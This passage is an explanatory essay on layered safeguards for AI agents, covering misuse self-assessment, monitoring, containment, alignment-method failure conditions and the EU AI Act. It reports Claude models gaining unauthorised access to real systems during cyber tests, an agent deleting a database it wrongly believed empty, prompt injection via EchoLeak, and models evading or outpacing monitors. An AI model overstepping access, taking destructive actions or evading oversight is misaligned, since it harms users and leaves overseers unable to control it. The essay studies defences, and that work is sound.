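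Rollback can't undo a password leak or recall an email that a customer has already read, so guards have to catch such mistakes before the agent acts. They should be strict about actions that could cause them and can be more relaxed about changes that are easy to reverse.

Unlike a car, a software agent can usually stop safely. A paused coding agent leaves the files as they are. The main exceptions are agents that run a live service and agents that stop halfway through a change, though transactions handle many cases of the second kind. Finding a simpler system that can finish the job is harder. No conventional program can take over an arbitrary programming task, so in practice the fallback is a read-only mode, a fixed script for one routine operation, or a person.

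Nobody knows how often agents cause such damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security products, counts 188 cases in which no attacker was involved. Like the accident reports discussed earlier, this count can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Misuse and mistaken beliefs

Much of what AI developers call defence in depth addresses misuse by users who want to do harm. These safeguards evaluate the user's request, while checks for mistaken beliefs evaluate whether the agent is right about the world. Lemkin wanted nothing harmful, so a perfect misuse detector would have let his conversation through. A record count wouldn't stop an attacker who knows the database is full and wants to delete it.

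Some attacks combine the two problems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them mistakes them for legitimate commands. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched by Microsoft, that could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Permission limits are especially valuable here because they restrict the damage from attacks as well as accidental errors.

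*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually specific figures for a misuse safeguard at Anthropic. After each response, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

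On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so if misuse is rare, most flags may still be false, for the base-rate reason explained earlier. The figures measure agreement with another AI classifier, so they exclude harmful conversations that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues also report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is better evidence that it is useful as an additional layer.

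Self-assessment would probably be much weaker against mistaken beliefs, because the model that judges the conversation is the one that acted in it. An agent that wrongly believes a database is empty is likely to judge that deleting it was harmless. A guard that relies on a car's own local model has the same weakness.

### What developers report about their own agents

Developers also use layered safeguards to control the agents that work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of proposed code changes, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach) and classifiers that block actions. It treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because so much depends on being able to undo an action.

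The report states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it concludes that catastrophic harm from unknown and pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". EDF, by contrast, claims that the EPR's protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. Anthropic's wording is probably as precise as the evidence allows, but nobody can multiply it by another layer's failure rate.

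Containment can itself depend on a false belief, such as the belief that a sandbox has no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Evaluators had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment at an outside organisation let the models reach the internet. Trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before starting the model would be a useful precondition check. Anthropic also attributes the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It says it has since improved its containment and monitoring.

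Most monitors read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that these monitors may become less effective because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models that deliberately evade monitors would be even harder to supervise.

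Anthropic also runs monitors based on interpretability research, which inspect a model's internal activity. Lindsey's December update acknowledges that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. More reliable monitors could be very useful against wrong world models, for instance by revealing that an agent believes it is in a test environment when it hasn't written this down. But even a perfect reading of the agent's beliefs wouldn't show whether they were true, so another component would still have to check which environment the agent was in.

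Outsiders have little information with which to compare developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish measurements of how well they oversee their agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators verify its safety practices. For defence in depth, the most useful figure would be how often all the layers miss the same dangerous action, because the tests described earlier found that language models share many of their misses.

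### Do alignment methods fail together?

Alignment methods are meant to make a model behave as people want, mostly through training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether using several of these methods would provide defence in depth or whether they would all fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai list seven conditions that could defeat an alignment method:

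- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or advances in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to undermine the method.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
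- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They then judge, from published research and their own reasoning, which conditions threaten each of seven methods.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | All except cost and collusion |
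| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | All except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
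| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The three cheapest methods to adopt are human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation. A developer who used all three would still be exposed to five of the seven failure conditions. Adding representation engineering would leave two, deception and generalisation. Adding debate as well would leave only generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, and on methods that fail under unusual conditions, even if those methods are individually less reliable.

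The table shows only whether a condition poses a non-negligible threat, so a 1% chance of failure counts the same as a 90% chance. The difference matters for layered safeguards because, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, joint failures become common when both methods usually fail in the same situations. Without these probabilities, counting shared conditions can help identify where methods might fail together, but it isn't enough to estimate the risk.

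Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it isn't fully consistent. For example, they list iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They also deliberately leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so the analysis doesn't cover most of the runtime layers described above.

Those layers are needed even if alignment works, because alignment training mainly affects what a model tries to do. A well-intentioned agent can still delete a database that it wrongly believes is empty. Dangerous generalisation, the condition that threatens six of the seven methods, is closely related to the problem of learned world models, because both involve behaviour in situations the training didn't cover.

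### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act (2024) mentions backups for high-risk AI systems but doesn't strictly require them. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must, as appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

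These articles cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in electricity supply. A coding agent like Replit's would not normally qualify. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce systemic risks, but don't mention backup plans. Road vehicles fall mainly under their own approval laws.

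Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate. It also doesn't require a backup to be independent of the system it protects, although a backup is of little use if an agent can delete it along with the original.
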